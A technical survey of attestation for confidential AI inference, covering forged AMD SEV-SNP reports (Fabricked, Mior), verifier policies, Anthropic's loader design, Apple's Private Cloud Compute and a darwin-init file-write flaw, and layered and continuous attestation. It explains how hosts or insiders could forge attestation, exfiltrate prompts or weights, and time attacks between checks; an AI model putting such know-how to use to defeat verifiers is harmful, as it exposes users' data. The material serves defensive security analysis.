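In the second test, the researchers turned on debugging for a CVM after it had attested, which let the host read and change all its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the CVM could not detect a failed one. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. A client that had already received a report showing that debugging was off would not be alerted to the change.

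The forged Fabricked report lists P1 as running, whereas the evidence from a loader that records nothing omits the payload P2. A policy that compares the exact launch digest is no stricter in practice than one that checks only the digest's signer, because the attacker can supply an approved value for either check.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw on 3 August 2025. AMD released patches to computer makers between 26 November and 15 December and published its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. The bulletin describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. The researchers could not test those two generations because they had no suitable motherboard.

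Requiring a minimum firmware version protects a verifier against Fabricked, because the attack leaves the root seed secret and unpatched firmware therefore cannot sign with the key for a patched version. The verifier should require at least version 29 of the SEV firmware on Milan, 28 on Genoa and 5 on Turin, the Zen 5 server series. It should apply this minimum to the version that the signing key corresponds to. Asad and colleagues explain that this version can be older than the one running, because AMD needs time after an update to make new certificates available.

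### More attacks on the same startup process

Schlüter and colleagues identified a second cause, separate from the missing check. The security processor issues write requests to main memory, but the network applies its routing rules for devices first. The researchers could not determine whether this is a hardware fault or intended behaviour.

A later, related attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), made the security processor write attacker-chosen values to the processor's internal control network. According to XCA, the project site for this series of attacks, the researchers used these writes to forge attestation and enable debugging on a victim's CVM.

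The next attack, Mior, redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the startup checks then pass even though critical protections were never set up. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the security processor reads values back to confirm them, and the card could return the values it had received.

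The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (13 November 2026) reports that Mior gave access to a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts and also produced false attestation reports. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. The fix for Fabricked, a separate flaw, does not stop Mior. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. A verifier that still used the minimum versions for Fabricked would accept a server vulnerable to Mior.

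| Generation | EntrySign | Extraction of the root seed | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 3 (Milan) | Fixed from version 24 | Demonstrated; AMD plans no fix | Fixed from version 29 | Potentially affected |
| Zen 4 (Genoa) | Fixed from version 23 | MilanLaunchy does not work; BadFuse untested | Fixed from version 28 | Potentially affected |
| Zen 5 (Turin) | Fixed, but AMD's bulletin gives no version for reports | MilanLaunchy does not work; BadFuse untested | Demonstrated; fixed from version 5 | Demonstrated |

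The versions are those of the SEV firmware. Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors are also vulnerable to EntrySign, but they don't support SEV-SNP.

### Refusing a generation or listing chips

A verifier can avoid the root-seed problem by refusing all Milan processors. It should identify them from AMD's certificates rather than the model number in the report, because an attacker with the seed can write any model number. AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family, so a verifier can stop accepting the one for Milan. This also rejects Milan servers run by honest operators, and an operator who has many of them must replace the hardware.

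A less drastic option is to accept reports only from chips on a list. Each VCEK certificate identifies a particular chip, so someone who takes a seed from a second-hand processor cannot use it to produce a report for a chip on the list. Meta's public log of chip certificates serves a similar purpose for WhatsApp.

The table shows how these checks perform against an attacker who wants the client to accept a false launch digest. The verdicts follow from how the keys work, not from published tests. The minimum firmware version is the one patched against Fabricked.

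| What the verifier requires | Attacker controls old firmware | Attacker uses Fabricked on unpatched firmware | Attacker has a Milan chip's root seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved launch digest | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Also a minimum version in the report | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Also the same minimum in AMD's certificate | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| All of these, and no Milan certificate | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
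| All of these except the ban on Milan, and a listed chip | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts only if the seed came from a listed chip |

Chip lists stop an outsider who bought a Milan server, but as the last cell shows, the operator can still replace the firmware on listed machines and extract their seeds. The client would need assurance that nobody had done this before or after the chip joined the list, which the chip cannot provide.

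Other hardware protections help only partly. Some motherboards refuse boot firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, which makes Fabricked and the Milan attack harder to carry out. According to Schlüter and colleagues, SEV-SNP does not interact with this protection, so its reports don't show a client whether the protection is active. AMD also lets manufacturers bind a processor to their own firmware, but Shen and Qin write that most leave the feature off and that MilanLaunchy can bypass it.

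Chip lists also don't work with every AMD report. Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using, so AMD offers them a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate doesn't identify the chip. Using the VLEK doesn't avoid the Milan problem, because the VCEK protects the VLEK's delivery to the server.

AMD can revoke a chip's certificate, and verifiers should check AMD's revocation list. But AMD has to know which chips are compromised, and someone who has extracted a chip's seed in private has no reason to report it.

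Switching to Intel processors avoids these flaws but does not end the risk of forged reports. *TEE.fail* extracted an Intel key, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged TDX reports by making writes to memory disappear. Both attacks need physical access, unlike the Milan attack. Schlüter and colleagues could not investigate whether an attack like Fabricked would work on Intel, because Intel doesn't document how it checks memory routing. Google's reviewers examined TDX for weaknesses to hostile boot firmware and found none, though they complained about missing specifications and source code.

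### Why software in the CVM cannot repair the root

Software in a CVM can check containers, hash model weights and verify a GPU, but an attacker with the signing key can forge the results of these checks along with the launch digest. The attacker copies the bundle of results that an honest server would send, updates it with the client's nonce and signs the bundle's hash. If the bundle must include a GPU report, the attacker can use a genuine one from another machine, as in the TEE.fail attack. A verifier that accepts the honest server's message will accept this one too unless it requires evidence from outside the bundle, because it can't tell the two messages apart.

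The approved software doesn't have to run, so a stricter package loader, a kernel that sandboxes ACPI bytecode or a safer model format would not protect a client whose prompt goes to a different program.

A repair has to come from a part of the system the attacker does not control. AMD could fix EntrySign through the security processor, which starts before the cores and could replace their faulty check. It could fix Fabricked by releasing firmware with a higher version number, because the secret root seed prevented old firmware from signing as the new version. On Milan, the seed itself and the permanent boot code would have to change.

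Shen and Qin propose that the hardware block writes to the fuses that hold the seed and that the chip stop accepting a replacement for AMD's public key. They also propose deriving the signing key from the firmware's exact contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would get a different key. With that change, new firmware could no longer sign with an older version's key, and AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number.

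The fuse controller can already check the seed for errors, which would make one of the two extraction methods harder, but AMD leaves these checks off. Turning them on might help existing chips, but it would not protect a seed that has already been extracted. An attacker can use that seed to sign reports that pass verification for as long as verifiers accept certificates for that chip.

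## Approved programs and closed software sets at Anthropic and Apple

Even on sound hardware, a server can run code its users know nothing about if its measured loader accepts new programs after launch. AI companies want such a loader because they change their model-serving code often. In 2025, Anthropic described one that accepts any program signed by its build system. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, instead fixes the whole set of programs when a server starts, and Apple lists every release in a public log.

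### A loader, a key server and three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out the general design. The design involves three parties who don't trust one another. The model's owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret, and the service provider wants to assure both that it can't read their secrets. A service can protect the model, the user's data or both.

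The design has three components:

- The inference service runs a loader in a protected environment on the provider's machine. The loader decrypts the weights and prompts, runs the model and returns the output.
- The provisioning procedure encrypts the weights before they reach the provider's storage.
- The build environment produces the loader and the measurement that a verifier should expect.

The loader contains no secrets and can run many models, so it should rarely need to change. A key server releases the key for the weights only after checking the loader's attestation report, and a user's client can protect a prompt in much the same way. The paper also allows a simpler arrangement in which the provider decrypts the prompt first and so can read it.

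Anyone who can edit the key server's policy can decrypt the weights. If the key server is a standard service in the owner's cloud account, an intruder with administrator rights can add a rule that grants access. The owner can avoid this by running a key server on its own machine, but then has to build and secure it. A third option is to run the key server inside the protected environment. Using security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models needing protection from the most capable states effectively require this third option.

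### Where Claude's prompts and weights would be readable

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, sketches how the company might apply the design to Claude. Two servers would handle each prompt. The API server decrypts the request, converts the text into tokens (the units a model processes) and encrypts them again. The inference server passes the encrypted tokens to the loader, which decrypts them for the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. Only the loader decrypts the weights. The post doesn't cover the security of the API server, although that server also decrypts every prompt.

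For accelerators that lack the H100's confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching the accelerator to the protected environment. Either the hardware lets only that environment access the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine as protected. They warn that this is not fully secure because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

Anthropic planned to run its loader for such accelerators in a separate virtual machine, with a TPM measuring each stage of the boot. The company wrote that sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the host software. The host software is therefore part of the trusted computing base, unlike in a CVM. A malicious host could read the loader's memory without changing any measurement.

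### Approval by a build server

The key server identifies the loader by its hash, but the loader accepts programs based on their signer. The signer must be Anthropic's continuous integration server, which builds and tests code automatically. Anthropic says this requirement ensures that several engineers have reviewed any code that runs.

Let K be the build server's public key. The loader accepts the set

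S = {P : P has a valid signature under K}.

Because the loader checks only who signed a program, its hash doesn't show which programs are in S, and the build server can add more at any time.

The post doesn't mention a record of each accepted program, a minimum version or an expiry date. Without an expiry date or a minimum version, S never shrinks, and an attacker who controls the untrusted part of the inference server can choose the worst program Anthropic has ever signed. Suppose that the company signs 250 releases a year and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is

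1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If only the latest five releases remained valid, it would be about 5%.

The power to approve code belongs to the engineers who review it, whoever administers the build server, and whoever sets the key server's policy. In the arrangement the post describes, all of them answer to Anthropic. That is reasonable for the weights, which Anthropic wants to protect. It protects prompts much less well because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, if one party controls the build, the others can't be sure it hasn't added a function that reveals their data. For the loader, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend source code that every party can audit, together with a reproducible build or another way to compare the program with its source. The post doesn't extend this recommendation to the programs that the loader accepts.

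### If the approver or the loader fails

An intruder who takes over the build server could sign a program that no reviewer has seen. The genuine loader would accept it, possibly after the key server had released the keys, and the program would then work on decrypted prompts and weights. Careful review of the source code doesn't help if a compromised compiler or build machine inserts malicious code afterwards.

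The program would still need a way to send the data out. The loader encrypts its results, but the attacker could be one of the customers who receive them. Another user's prompt of a few kilobytes would fit in a single answer. Stealing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take 100 million answers of 10 kilobytes each. Anthropic mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth as a possible addition to the loader. Such limits would slow the theft of weights considerably but do little to protect prompts.

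A flaw in the loader is worse, because the loader holds the keys and enforces the signature check. As with old boot loaders, someone could start a retired version and exploit its known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The key server's owner can prevent it by removing the old version's measurement from the policy.

In June 2025, Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to forecast what features might result. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI services, described Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. It also noted that Anthropic had published neither code nor program files. Nobody outside the company can therefore test the design, even if Anthropic runs it internally.

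### Apple's fixed list of code

PCC's original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its operating systems. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the service, a server can run only code in its trust cache, a list that Apple signs and approves for that particular server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor on the chip, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server is running.

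Apple's signature therefore covers a complete set,

C = {P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ},

and signing another program later doesn't make a running server accept it. To add that program, Apple has to produce a new release with different measurements.

Apple left remote shells, interactive debugging tools and any general-purpose logging system out of PCC, and its engineers can't add them during an outage. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server. PCC also blocks just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code as it runs. Blocking it doesn't stop an approved program from following instructions in a data file, as Python does when it loads a pickle file, so how strictly a closed list limits what can run depends on which interpreters it includes.

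A release reaches a user's phone as follows:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the release's code in an append-only log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. Apple publishes the program files within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available sooner.
3. When the phone needs PCC, a load balancer offers it a small group of servers. The phone checks their certificates and attested measurements.
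4. The phone encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Any other server receives nothing it can decrypt.

As with Meta's artifact log, a phone can accept a release before any outsider has examined it. But Apple can't hide that the release exists. It also can't easily target one person with a malicious release, because an outside relay hides the phone's internet address and the load balancer has no information identifying who sent a request.

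*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both operates the service and controls its hardware root of trust. If someone inside Apple compromised that root, users would have no independent evidence of it. Apple relies partly on procedures to prevent tampering. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. These steps make large-scale tampering harder, but users have to trust Apple or the observer that they were carried out.

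### A settings file that the attestation missed

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that company researcher Drinor Selmanaj found in darwin-init, one of PCC's trusted intermediaries. It is the first program to run after a server's kernel starts. It has full administrator rights, fetches the server's configuration, and installs the sealed bundles that contain the operating system and services. One of its archive-unpacking routines did not check where the files would end up, so a crafted archive could place files outside the intended folder.

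Two other checks could have stopped the attack, but the function for validating each bundle's configuration was empty, and the configuration could omit the bundle's expected hash. The program compared the installed bundles with the ones the configuration requested, but that gives no protection when an attacker supplies the configuration.

Selmanaj used the flaw to add a settings file for telemetry, the operating data a server reports about itself, and sent some of that data to an outside machine. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that the data included token counts, timings and request identifiers, but the published work shows no stolen prompts. The altered server and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field Selmanaj could inspect.

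The file survived because darwin-init finishes by restarting only the programs above the kernel. This doesn't restart the Secure Enclave, which is when Apple's design erases the data volume.

The tests took place in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Nobody has reported an attack on a live server. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the attacker would need a privileged network position. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid a $150,000 reward.

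This attack resembles the one on WhatsApp's CVMs, where a settings file from the host could load a foreign library with administrator rights. On PCC, the trust cache should block such a library, and the published attack used only programs that Apple had approved. Apple's limits on logging also restricted what those programs could send. The closed set therefore seems to have reduced the damage considerably. But attesting all code on a server, as Apple says it does, was not enough to protect users. A file that contained no code changed where their metadata went, and no phone could have refused the altered server on the evidence that Selmanaj saw.

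The log is an advantage for Apple here, since an outsider found the flaw using published software and tools. But the log also keeps the flawed releases permanently, so a phone benefits from the fix only if it stops accepting those releases.

PCC now has many more inputs for researchers to examine. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a revision of Apple's PCC Security Guide on 7 July. ConductAtlas lists topics including settings Apple can change while a server runs, files distributed from the cloud, and an agent that coordinates the use of tools across servers. It also lists transitive trust, in which one PCC server checks another's attestation on behalf of the phone, as WhatsApp's orchestrator does.

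### Apple software on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that support TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. These servers run new models that Apple built using technology behind Google's Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run alongside them.

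Because Apple no longer controls the hardware, it asks for evidence about the host as well as the CVM. It includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and plans to publish their program files. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack for this purpose. If this works as planned, researchers could inspect the software that supplies a CVM's ACPI tables, and a phone could reject a server running a modified version.

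Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A forged Intel report, like those TEE.fail produced, should therefore fail without matching evidence from the second vendor.

However, the two vendors are not equally independent of the operator. Google makes the Titan chip and houses the Intel processors, so a Google insider might be able to attack both roots. The ledger lists the machines that belong to the service but can't prove that nobody has opened them.

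Apple keeps control over the software because its phones trust only PCC software that Apple has approved. If a government ordered Google to install a modified build, Apple would also have to approve it, and the build would have to appear in the log. These safeguards don't address orders for physical access. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought.

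Apple wrote in June that the Google version would gain its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so the servers did not meet all the announced guarantees on the first day. Apple also promised to update the Security Guide again later in the year.

### OpenPcc on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* aims for similar protection on hardware that anyone can buy. It lists seven requirements:

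- encryption that ends only at the server running the model
- deletion of user data after each request
- reproducible builds
- anonymity for users
- remote attestation
- a root of trust separate from the service's operator
- hardware that is not exclusive to one company

The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model, in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Intel Trust Authority signs one attestation result for both devices, and the client checks it before sending a prompt. A gateway stores the signed result for up to five minutes, which lets many requests share it. The gateway can't read the requests because it has no decryption keys.

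Obtaining a result takes 2,032 milliseconds once the system has warmed up, and the client's checks take another 1.53. If N requests share one result and each includes the client's checks, the average cost per request is

2,032 / N + 1.53 milliseconds,

or 21.9 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000.

The researchers compared the prototype with an unprotected service with the same structure, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The wait for the first token rose by a median of 6.73%, and by at most 28.9%, which occurred with a single short prompt. Generation of later tokens slowed by a median of 3.78%.

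These figures are encouraging but depend heavily on the baseline, an unprotected service that also sent its traffic through a gateway. The gateway slowed that service to 26 tokens per second for each user with 64 simultaneous prompts of 1,024 tokens, compared with 63 when the model ran directly. A slow baseline makes any added delay look smaller. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger throughput losses for a Llama model of the same size, though with different hardware and software.

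The prototype is also less complete than its comparison table suggests. The table gives *OpenPcc* full marks for reproducible builds and anonymity, but the researchers list a reproducible image, a transparency log and a privacy relay as future work. The server currently boots from an ordinary Debian image, and the gateway can see each user's IP address.

The main gap is in the client's policy. According to the security analysis, the measurements cover the firmware, kernel and application, and a modified image would fail the check. But the client, as described in the implementation, checks only the firmware's digest. If that is the whole policy, an operator could keep the approved firmware, start a modified image that logs prompts, and still pass. TDX's runtime registers could provide the missing evidence about the kernel, and the kernel could then check the application's files. The client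 also accepts processors whose security updates are out of date.

None of this undermines the aim of an open PCC, but it shows that the cryptography is a small part of the work. Most of the work is building an image that outsiders can reproduce exactly and making the client require it. The researchers say nobody has yet solved this at production scale.

### Who can add code unseen

The three systems give different people the power to add a program without outsiders noticing.

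| | Anthropic's 2025 design | Apple's PCC | *OpenPcc* prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| What admits a program | A signature from Anthropic's build server | An Apple-signed list, fixed while the server runs | Its presence in the operator's disk image |
| What the checked evidence identifies | The loader | The complete set of code | The firmware and the GPU's state |
| Who can add a program | Whoever controls the build server | Apple, through a new release | The operator |
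| How outsiders could notice | No way described | A new log entry, then the program files within 90 days | No way until the client checks the rest of the image |

The table covers only code. Apple's entry would look worse if the table included settings files, as Selmanaj's attack shows. The entries are also based on the assumption that nobody can forge a report.

Anthropic says it is exploring letting other parties validate its trusted code and run their own key servers, which might narrow the difference. An independent key server could refuse a loader that the server's owner hadn't reviewed. But if the key server checks only the loader's hash, as in the current description, it can't stop Anthropic's build server from signing a new program for that loader. The outside party would also have to approve each program, or the loader would have to report what it runs.

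### Speed, secrecy and inspection

Approval by signer suits code that changes often. Anthropic expects this of most of its inference server, and with a fixed loader those changes need no new reference values. The company can deploy an urgent fix as soon as its engineers have reviewed it. It can also keep the programs private, which matters because the code that runs a model on an accelerator can reveal the model's architecture, one of the secrets this design is meant to protect.

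The drawback is that users must trust Anthropic's reviewers and build server completely. A reviewer can sign a program without noticing what it will load, as Microsoft did with Reloader. Outsiders could at least obtain Reloader and find the fault, but they could not obtain a program that exists only on Anthropic's servers.

A closed, logged set gives outsiders that opportunity but places a considerable burden on the operator. Apple has to publish every production image, maintain research tools and pay researchers for the flaws they find. It built a new model-serving system for PCC, and its engineers must handle outages without a shell or debugger. Competitors and attackers can study the program files. Even a small change requires a new release and a new log entry.

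I think signer approval is adequate for protecting weights from a cloud provider if old signatures expire. The closed set is clearly better for a promise of privacy to users, because they need protection from the company making the promise. A company could combine some of the advantages of both by logging the hash of every program it signs and having the loader reject any program that isn't in the log. The code would stay secret, and updates would be nearly as fast. Outsiders would see each time the company introduced a program, but they couldn't find out what the program did.

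## What layered checks can guarantee

Apple's phones check a server's measurements, a public log of releases and, for the machines at Google, two roots of trust. An attacker who gets past one check is supposed to fail at another. Whether this works depends on which component inspects which, in what order, and how much the checks have in common. Paul Rowe, Joshua Guttman and colleagues, many of them at the US research organisation MITRE, have studied what a verifier can conclude when no inspection finds a problem.

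### Recent or deep corruption

An inspection, such as a hash of a file, a virus scan or a search through a running kernel's memory, can reveal that an attacker has corrupted a component, but it can't prevent the corruption. The attacker may corrupt the component just after the inspection, or may corrupt the inspecting program so that it reports no problem. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) examines how much harder the attacker's task becomes when other components inspect that program.

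Consider a machine with three layers above its root of trust, R:

- A, a small and well-protected program, which R inspects
- V, a scanner, which A inspects
- S, the model server, which V inspects

Suppose the inspections happen in that order, from the bottom up, and all three find nothing wrong. In fact, the attacker had corrupted S before V inspected it. A sound V would have noticed, so V must have been corrupt at that moment. But A had inspected V earlier and found no problem, which leaves two possibilities:

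- V was sound when A inspected it. The attacker then corrupted V in the short time before V inspected S.
- V was already corrupt. A sound A would have noticed, so the attacker must have corrupted A, which lies deeper in the system.

Rowe proves this for any number of components. Let D(S) be the components that inspect S, plus those the inspectors need to work properly, such as the kernel beneath a scanner. Suppose every component in D(S) is inspected before S, and no inspection finds a problem. An attacker who has hidden a corrupt S must then have corrupted a member of D(S) after its own inspection, or a member of D(D(S)) at some earlier time. In the example, D(S) contains only V, and D(D(S)) contains only A.

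The proof assumes that nobody has corrupted R, that no component depends on itself, even indirectly, and that the inspections took place in the stated order. It also assumes that a sound inspector with sound support recognises every corrupt target. Rowe concedes that real inspections are less accurate, since one that examines only part of a program's memory can miss a corruption. The theorem therefore gives the strongest conclusion that any real system could support, and none if the root fails.

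### What the wrong order loses

An attacker can hide a corrupted S if V inspects S before A inspects V. The attacker corrupts both S and V months in advance. When the attestation begins, V reports that S is clean. The attacker then restores V to its original state, so A finds nothing wrong with it. The verifier receives the same three clean results as before.

| Order of inspection | What the attacker must do to hide a corrupt S |
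|---|---|
| A, then V, then S | Corrupt V between two inspections, or corrupt A |
| A, then S, then V | Corrupt V at any earlier time, and restore it between two inspections |

If the checks run in the wrong order, the attacker doesn't have to tamper with A or compromise any component during the attestation. The attacker still has to restore V quickly, but Rowe suggests that this may be easier than corrupting it.

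A corrupt kernel can likewise make a sound scanner miss malware by hiding the folder that contains it, so the kernel also has to be inspected before the scan.

The theorem is useful only if deep components are harder to corrupt and "recent" means a short time. A verifier can enforce a short time by sending a nonce, requiring the inspections of V and S to happen after the nonce is sent, and rejecting late answers. In a typical CVM, however, the processor measures the kernel only at launch. If that kernel checks a model file 30 days later, an attacker could have corrupted the kernel at any point in those 30 days, and the corruption would still count as recent.

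### Showing the order to a remote verifier

A remote verifier cannot observe the inspections, so it has to infer their order from a signed report. Rowe examined three ways to record the results in a TPM.

In the simplest layered check, every component extends the same register in turn. But if V is corrupt, it can extend the register with the clean results that R and A would have recorded, without any inspection taking place. Giving each component its own protected register prevents this impersonation, but separate registers don't show which component recorded its result first.

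Rowe's solution is to nest the signed reports. Let n be the verifier's nonce, and let a, v and s be the results for A, V and S. The TPM produces

Q₁ = sign(n, a),
Q₂ = sign(n, Q₁, v),
Q₃ = sign(n, Q₂, s).

A has to put Q₁ into its register before adding v, and V has to put Q₂ into its register before adding s. Nobody can forge Q₂ in advance, so V must have recorded its result after A did.

Even this proves only the order in which results were recorded. V could inspect S early, wait for Q₂, and then record the old result. Rowe therefore also assumes that a sound component discards its results and repeats its inspection whenever a layer below it is inspected again. With that assumption, clean nested reports give the original guarantee that either the inspections happened from the bottom up or the attacker made a recent or deep corruption.

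These conditions are hard to meet. A physical TPM has few registers and distinguishes only five groups of components, so Rowe turned to virtual TPMs to give every component its own register. Rowe also expected the rule about discarding old results to be hard to enforce on an ordinary operating system.

### Copland and the path of the evidence

Copland is a language for writing down such a plan precisely enough for software to analyse it. A Copland phrase states who inspects what, where, and in which order. If A runs in a protected place k, and V and S run in an ordinary place u, the plan could be

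@k [A u V → !] −<− @u [V u S → !].

In words, A inspects V from k, and k signs the result. V then inspects S from u, and u signs that result. The symbol < requires the left half to finish before the right half starts, and the minus signs mean that neither half receives earlier evidence as input. Replacing < with ~ would let both halves run at once, so V could inspect S before A had inspected V.

The language also helps protect results on their way to the verifier, a problem Rowe's theorem does not address. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) observes that the phrase fixes the structure of the evidence in advance, so a verifier would notice a missing or rearranged part. An attacker could therefore escape notice only by changing the results themselves. If k did not sign its result and the result travelled through u, a corrupt V could replace the result that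 exposes it with a clean value.

The paper gives procedures for finding every component that could alter a given result and for checking whether an attacker could alter all the copies the verifier sees. Another procedure rewrites a phrase to minimize opportunities for such changes. The researchers checked their proofs with Coq, a program for verifying mathematical arguments.

Signing the result about S early, at u, protects it from components further along the path, but a corrupt V can still submit a false result for signing. The plan therefore has to rely on A's inspection to detect a corrupt V.

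### A Linux machine designed for attestation

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing Linux tools can meet these conditions. It treats attestation as a game in which the attacker may corrupt components and later restore them, and wins if the verifier approves a corrupt machine. A verifier that rejects every machine never loses this game, so a useful design must also approve sound ones.

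Their main test machine passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs handle each message in turn: one receives it, one rewrites it, one filters it and one sends it on. The rewriting and filtering programs follow rules in configuration files.

The researchers used SELinux, a Linux system of access rules, to stop other programs from interfering with the messages or the configuration files. They did not try to protect every program on the machine, because a single new flaw would have undone that work. Their general rule is that an attested property should depend only on a limited, predictable and measurable part of the system.

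IMA checks the main programs when they start and blocks altered ones. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) inspects the kernel again while it runs. It looks for lasting changes to the kernel's code paths and data, because an attacker who enters through an unknown flaw usually has to change something to stay.

All the layers together slowed the machine by about 1.3%. The researchers later applied the same rules to a different application and to a CVM on SEV-SNP. This is encouraging evidence that layering need not slow a system much, but the design does not resist every attacker. The researchers had to make two compromises to work with existing Linux mechanisms, and their threat model excludes attacks that exploit those compromises. They recommend changes that would let the design resist those attacks too.

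### Repeating the checks

MITRE and two companies have proposed a way to keep attestation evidence recent on a machine that runs for weeks. Their draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), was released for comment in May and divides the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Main evidence | When the machine collects it |
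|---|---|---|
| Platform | The processor's signed report, firmware versions, and GPU reports if the policy requires them | At boot, with fresh evidence for each attested connection |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the kernel, containers and other approved files | At boot and when containers start or change |
| Runtime | Kernel structures, loaded kernel modules, new programs and network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

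If a check in any layer fails, the customer's systems withdraw the keys the machine needs for its work. Unusual behaviour by an application can produce a warning instead, which gives operators time to learn what is normal. If a machine sends no evidence for twice the usual interval, the system treats this as a failure. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it.

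In Rowe's terms, each repeated inspection restarts the period in which an attacker can act. If a deeper component inspects the kernel every minute, an attacker who wants to hide behind a corrupt kernel must either act within about a minute, rather than the 30 days since launch, or corrupt the deeper component too.

The attacker can still do harm in that minute. Suppose a server handles 50 prompts per second. An attacker who takes control just after a check could read

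50 × 60 = 3,000 prompts

before the next one. By also blocking the reports, the attacker could stretch this to 6,000 prompts before the 120-second limit expires.

A very short attack may escape detection. If an attacker stays for six seconds and then restores everything, an inspection at a random moment in each minute has a 10% chance (6/60) of detecting the change. An attacker who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero. The draft recommends that customers also be able to request an immediate check, which makes the schedule less predictable. A log of started programs helps more against such attacks because its entries remain after the attacker leaves, provided the kernel was sound when it wrote them.

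More frequent checks don't help against an attack that the check cannot see. The draft names several:

- Kernel debugging features can redirect the kernel's execution without changing the tables that a basic inspection hashes.
- An attacker can change a piece of data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator, without changing any code.
- A compromised program can hide stolen data in connections that it normally makes.
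- Python and similar languages can load code while running that a record of files doesn't include.

Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose the gaps in their kernel inspections. In their design, the machine checks model weights as it decrypts them, using encryption that detects any alteration. It does not hash the weights at boot because the files can exceed 100 gigabytes.

### From a running program to its source code

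Continuous checks can confirm that an approved program is still running, but a verifier may know nothing about that program except its hash. An attested build connects the hash to source code. Hugenroth and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) extended it to tests of the code. The method is meant for companies that want to keep their source code and finished programs secret.

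It uses two additional attested programs, a builder and an auditor, and works as follows:

1. The company gives its source code to the builder, which runs in protected memory. The builder compiles the code and produces a signed report containing (s, b, m), where s is the hash of the source code, b the hash of the build settings and m the measurement of the finished program.
2. The company gives the same source code to the auditor, which runs tests on it. The auditor's signed report contains (s, b, t, r), where t stands for the test settings and r for the results. It also includes a hash of any private material the tests needed, such as a formal proof.
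3. The company starts the finished program on its server, whose own attestation report contains m.
4. The verifier checks all three reports and confirms that s, b and m match wherever they appear.

The verifier can then conclude, without seeing the source code, that the running program came from code that produced the results r. Imamura's demonstration ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes, inside Intel SGX, an older form of protected memory.

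This could help with the gap in Anthropic's design, where outsiders know nothing about the programs the build server signs. But outsiders would still have to trust people they cannot see unless they could inspect the builder and the auditor. Imamura therefore requires both to be open source and reproducible, or at least available as program files. Even an inspectable builder can contain an unnoticed malicious compiler, which could add a backdoor to sound source code and then correctly report the measurement of the result.

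The meaning of a good result depends on the test. A formal proof can show that a program meets a specification under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that the program didn't fail during that run. Bandit could miss a backdoor that doesn't resemble any of the mistakes it looks for. A source code audit also misses a harmful settings file that the program reads later, unless the company includes that file in the audit.

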